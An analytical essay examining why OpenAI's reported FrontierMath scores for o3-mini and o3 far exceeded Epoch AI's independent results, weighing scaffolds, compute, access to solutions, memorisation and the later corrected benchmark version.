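o3-mini's scores on SWE-bench Verified show how much a scaffold can matter. The model scored 39% with Agentless and 61% with OpenAI's internal tools, and OpenAI's main chart lists 48.9%. The 22-point gap between the first two scores is about as large as the gap between the FrontierMath results of 11% and 32%. The relative difference is smaller, since 61% is about 1.6 times 39%, while 32% is almost three times 11%.

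Scaffolds also matter more on software tasks, because good tools help the model find the right files in a large project, edit them and run tests. In a later review of how people run benchmarks, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. On GPQA Diamond, where a model only has to pick one of four answers, different prompts and temperatures moved the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss between 74% and 80%, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of the setup on FrontierMath scores is probably somewhere in between, because the model benefits from running code but has no large project to search. Better instructions and a better Python tool could have helped o3-mini, but it would be surprising if they had tripled its score without more computation.

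A scaffold can use more computation by running the model many times and submitting the most common answer. Suppose the model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts and its wrong answers rarely agree. About 13 of 64 attempts will be correct, so the correct answer will almost always be the most common. This method doesn't help with problems the model never solves.

Epoch AI's repeated runs of later models give a rough idea of the highest score voting could produce. GPT-5 solved 29% of the February 2025 set in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs, while o4-mini solved 33% at least once in 20 runs. So even a scaffold that always picked out the correct answer from 20 attempts by o4-mini would have scored only about as high as the 32% OpenAI reported for the older o3-mini. Actual voting would score lower, because the most common answer is sometimes wrong. The November 2024 set may have been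 somewhat easier, but voting over ordinary attempts still looks insufficient to produce 32%.

Longer reasoning within each attempt is a better candidate. Glazer saw long, self-correcting traces from OpenAI's high-scoring run, which are direct evidence for it. He did not know how much of the improvement came from longer reasoning, and said voting, tools and scaffolding might also have contributed. After reading his account, a FrontierMath contributor wrote under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that the gap was probably due largely to OpenAI reporting its best internal version while Epoch tested the public one.

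An experiment with GPT-5 seems at first to count against this explanation. GPT-5 scored 25% in Epoch's usual scaffold, which has a limit of 100,000 tokens per problem, and 29% with ten times that limit. If a tenfold increase in the limit added only four points for GPT-5, it is hard to see how compute could have added 21 for o3-mini.

But GPT-5 had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of the problems. On nearly all the others it stopped by itself, and a higher limit does not make a model think for longer if it would have stopped anyway. Solving every problem on which it had run out of tokens would have added three points, so at least one of the four points must have come from chance or from the model working differently because the prompt mentioned the larger limit. Raising a limit that GPT-5 seldom reached did not help it much, but a scaffold that sends a model back to check its work, or keeps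 it going after it would normally have answered, could have a much larger effect.

o3-mini was also the weaker of the two models and may have used its tokens less efficiently, so the limit could have lowered its score more. But Epoch AI raised the limit in November 2025 because models were exceeding it increasingly often, which suggests that earlier models had exceeded it less often. The limit was therefore probably not the reason o3-mini scored only 11% in Epoch's test. If compute explains most of the gap, OpenAI must have had a way to make the model use more compute that ordinary API customers did not have, as Glazer believed.

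### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI had the solutions to most of FrontierMath, and probably to every problem used for its 32% score. Epoch was still preparing the holdout set in January 2025, and Glazer had said it would draw on problems OpenAI had never seen. If so, those problems were newer than the November 2024 set.

Critics also found the scores by tier suspicious. OpenAI's run did not show the steep drop on harder problems that Epoch had found at medium effort. A model that had memorised the answers would show no such drop, because the difficulty of the mathematics would not affect its score.

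The pattern is weak evidence, though. The model scored 28% on Tier 3 and 33% on the rest, a difference of five points with a standard error of about eight, so its true success rate could have been 20 points lower on Tier 3. The tiers also describe difficulty for people. A problem can be in Tier 3 partly because it requires specialised knowledge, and language models cover more areas of mathematics than any single mathematician does.

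Memorisation also does not explain why the two scores differ. If OpenAI had trained o3-mini on the solutions, that training would have helped the model in every test. Yet it scored 10% or less on the same problems when OpenAI ran it without tools, and 11% when Epoch ran it on a set that probably included nearly all of them. Training on the solutions could explain the gap only if OpenAI had tested a different version of the model from the one it released. The long traces that Glazer described, in which the model made mistakes and corrected them, also look more like problem-solving than recall.

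Tuning the scaffold is harder to rule out. The contributor who blamed the gap on OpenAI's internal version also thought the company was probably "hill-climbing" on FrontierMath, at least indirectly, by tuning its system to raise the score. Such tuning would raise OpenAI's result but not Epoch's, which fits the published scores. A good scaffold developed entirely on other problems would have the same effect, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether OpenAI tuned its scaffold to FrontierMath.

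Even if OpenAI tuned its scaffold on FrontierMath, luck would account for only a small part of the improvement, perhaps four points if it had picked the best of 20 scaffolds. Most of the 21-point rise would have to come from a system that was better at solving such problems, although it might be less impressive on other mathematics.

The holdout set was meant to settle such doubts, but in March 2025 no results from it seemed to be public, and Epoch has since published holdout results only for later models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 whose solutions OpenAI had, and 42% of the 53 whose solutions it did not have. This 10-point difference is in the direction one would expect from cheating, but its standard error is about 7.5 points, and Epoch did not consider it statistically significant.

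On Tier 4, however, OpenAI's models did better on the problems that OpenAI did not have. OpenAI has 28 of the 48 problems, with their solutions, and Epoch withholds the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the withheld ones. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives 18% and 50% for the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro. By the time of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro had solved eight Tier 4 problems at least once, and five of them were withheld. The withheld problems may be easier, but an OpenAI model that depended on leaked solutions should not do better without them.

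This makes it less likely that OpenAI routinely trains its models on the FrontierMath solutions, though none of it directly tests the January 2025 run.

### The released o3 scores about 10%

On 18 April 2025, two days after OpenAI released o3, Epoch published its own result for the model. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported a score of about 10%, compared with the 25.2% OpenAI had announced in December. The newer o4-mini scored between 15% and 19%. The small o3-mini scored 11%, slightly above o3, but chance could easily explain the difference.

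OpenAI's December figure came from the November 2024 set, so a change in the problems could again explain part of the gap. The shift towards Tier 3 could have lowered the score from 25.2% to about 20%, but no further. In this case there is also good evidence that Epoch and OpenAI tested different models.

Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released o3 for speed, cost and practical use, so the model's results could differ from those of the December version (reported in Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*). OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, but another organisation had found a similar drop on a test that OpenAI did not own.

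ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, had tested the December model, which it calls o3-preview. That model scored 76% even with limited compute. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it answered only 37 of 100 puzzles, too few for ARC Prize to list the result on its leaderboard.

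OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from o3-preview, had less test-time compute available, and was tuned for chat and other products. It also said it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not trained the released model directly on it. This difference in training could account for some of the drop in the ARC-AGI-1 score. It is less useful for explaining the FrontierMath scores, because OpenAI had promised not to train on that benchmark.

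The two o3 tests support Epoch's suspicion about compute, because OpenAI confirmed that it had announced scores for o3 under conditions that customers could not reproduce. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI tested a different version of o3-mini from the one it released. OpenAI published the 32% score on the day it released o3-mini, and in the announcement it attributed the score to o3-mini at high effort and did not mention a separate preview version.

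### The corrected benchmark

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. After people had checked the flags, Epoch released a second version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. In Tiers 1 to 3, it corrected 123 problems and removed five.

Some errors were in the wording of a problem and others in the grading. In January 2026, for example, Epoch found that its grader was rejecting correct answers to one Tier 4 problem and that another was misstated. Several models had correctly answered one of the public problems as written, but its author had meant to ask a different question.

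Such errors make both o3-mini scores uncertain, because the model may have lost marks for correct work, but they do little to explain the gap. If 42% of the problems in each set were impossible to get right, Epoch's 11% would correspond to 19% of the sound problems, and OpenAI's 32% to 55%. The ratio between the two scores would stay the same.

The calculation that gave 17% to 20% already counts every problem added after November 2024 as one that o3-mini failed, whether the problem was too hard or broken. Errors could have lowered Epoch's score more if they were concentrated in those problems, but that would not change the calculated range.

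The problems with mistakes in the answer key might help settle the question of access. A model that had not seen the key would rarely give the same wrong answer, whereas a model trained on it could reproduce the mistake. Several such matches in the high-scoring run would be hard to explain without access to the key, although a model can sometimes make the same mistake as the person who wrote the problem.

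Epoch has tested some older models on the corrected problems, but no corrected score for o3-mini appears to be public. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces the announcement, in which Epoch promises new scores for "a selection of notable models" and names recent versions of Claude Opus, but not o3-mini.

All models score higher on the second version, but their ranking is similar. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first in June, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. The corrections account for some of the rise since o3-mini, but even the adjusted figure of 19% is far below 87%.

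Now that the best models score close to the maximum, Epoch has moved on to harder tests. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's index of mathematical ability, which combines several benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. The same month, Epoch announced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean within a fixed budget. Nobody had solutions when Epoch selected the problems, so Epoch had none to share with a developer.
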